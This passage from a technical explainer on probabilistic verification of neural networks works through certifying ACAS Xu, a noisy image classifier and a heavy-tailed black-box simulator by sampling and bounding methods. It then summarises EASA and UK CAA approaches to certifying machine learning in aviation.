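A limit of 0.1% would be harder to prove. Most of the 1.53% probably comes from the tails of the input distribution. Five Gaussian inputs all fall within three standard deviations of their means with probability 0.9866, and the lower bound on the satisfaction probability stays below that value in all of Li and colleagues' ACAS Xu results. On two of the tanh networks, the bound comes within 0.0002 of it. If the method leaves out the tails, only about 0.19% of the probability was undecided within three standard deviations.

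If the 0.1% limit applies only inside the region, halving the undecided part would be enough. This takes about 16 times as many boxes by the rule for five inputs, or roughly 12 minutes. ProbStar's exact run takes 21 minutes, and its result would meet the limit even if the true probability were 100 times larger. If the limit also covers the tails, the engineer has to enlarge the region first. A box that extends 4.3 standard deviations in each direction leaves out 0.01% of the probability, but it contains more linear pieces and will take longer to analyze.

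### An image classifier with noisy pixels

Suppose an image classifier must keep its answer with probability at least 0.999 when every pixel has independent Gaussian noise. Splitting the input range is infeasible with thousands of pixels, and exact enumeration would involve far too many pieces.

Plain sampling is the best choice for most purposes. The engineer draws 6,905 noisy copies of the image and accepts the classifier if none of them changes the answer. This takes about 5 seconds at the speed Webb and colleagues measured for a classifier with 2 million parameters. BaB-prob can take up to two minutes on much smaller classifiers, and its result, as implemented, also has a confidence level.

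When the noise is very weak, a deterministic verifier may be able to prove that the classifier's answer rarely changes. An ImageNet classifier has about 150,000 inputs, and a box that extends 5.8 standard deviations each way contains the noise with probability 0.999. If α,β-CROWN proves that the answer stays the same throughout this box, then it stays the same under the noise with probability at least 0.999. But the box also includes noise much larger than is typical, with every pixel at its limit at once, so a failed proof gives little information about how often the classifier changes its answer.

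Rarer failures take longer to rule out by sampling. On the same classifier, certifying that the violation probability is at most 10⁻⁶ with 99.9% confidence takes about 83 minutes for one image, while 10⁻⁹ takes about 58 days. Multilevel splitting gives an estimate in 5 to 15 minutes, but without a confidence level.

All these results concern noise around a single image. To certify the classifier for everyday use, the engineer can draw a new image from the population for each run and add noise to it. 6,905 such runs then bound the probability that noise changes the classifier's answer on a randomly chosen image. This takes no more computation than certifying one image, but the classifier can still fail often on some kinds of image if they are rare enough.

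### A black box with heavy-tailed inputs

The third case is a complete simulator that contains a network and has Cauchy-distributed disturbances. The engineer cannot see the network's weights, so the only methods left are plain sampling and possibly splitting.

A sampling test still works when the disturbance has heavy tails and no mean, because it records only whether each run stayed in the target set. Summaries such as "the mean plus three standard deviations" are unreliable here, because the sample standard deviation of Cauchy data keeps growing as more data arrives.

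The number of runs matters more here because each one can be slow. In the taxiing example of Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 381 simulations took two hours, or about 19 seconds each. At that rate, 6,905 runs would take 36 hours on one computer.

A less strict requirement may be more realistic. Certifying a violation probability of at most 1% with 99% confidence takes 459 runs without a failure, or 2.4 hours. But a system with a true violation probability of 0.2% passes this test only 40% of the time. Allowing two failures raises the number of runs to about 840 and the time to 4.4 hours, but the same system then passes 76% of the time. The engineer has to choose between the two tests before seeing any results.

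If the weights of a standalone network were available, PV could attempt a proof, because the Cauchy distribution has a simple formula for the probability of an interval. With four inputs, PV would need boxes extending to about ±4,096 to leave less than 0.1% of the probability outside. PV doubles the range with each cut, so this takes only 12 doublings in each direction. ProbStar would not work because it requires truncated Gaussian inputs.

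### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on the development process as a whole. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works alongside them (Level 2). EASA planned to apply this general framework to specific areas of aviation in a second proposal in 2026.

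The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* says new rules are necessary because the existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. It lists the four parts of EASA's framework: trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and safety risk mitigation. The framework sets objectives for developers but does not prescribe verification tools.

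In a March 2020 report on their joint project, the European aviation regulator EASA and the avionics company Daedalean list providing performance guarantees among the challenges of using neural networks in safety-critical systems. Deterministic proofs and probability bounds could both serve as evidence, but a developer would have to justify the input region or distribution as well as the method.

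The developer also has to connect a result for one network run to the safety of a whole flight. A network that issues one command per second runs 3,600 times an hour. If each run has a violation probability of 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one violation in an hour could be as high as 0.36%. The chance is lower if violations cluster, and many violations may not affect the aircraft's safety.

Conversely, advisories that each look harmless can add up to a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) therefore analyzes the aircraft and the networks together. It rounds the aircraft's state to a grid, so that the networks receive only finitely many inputs, and works backwards from collisions to find starting positions that lead to them. The analysis only has to run the networks, which avoids both the difficulty of bounding large networks and the rounding errors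 of verifiers. It found the system unsafe. Earlier simulations had estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. The two results are compatible because the analysis checks whether a collision can happen, while the simulations estimated how often.
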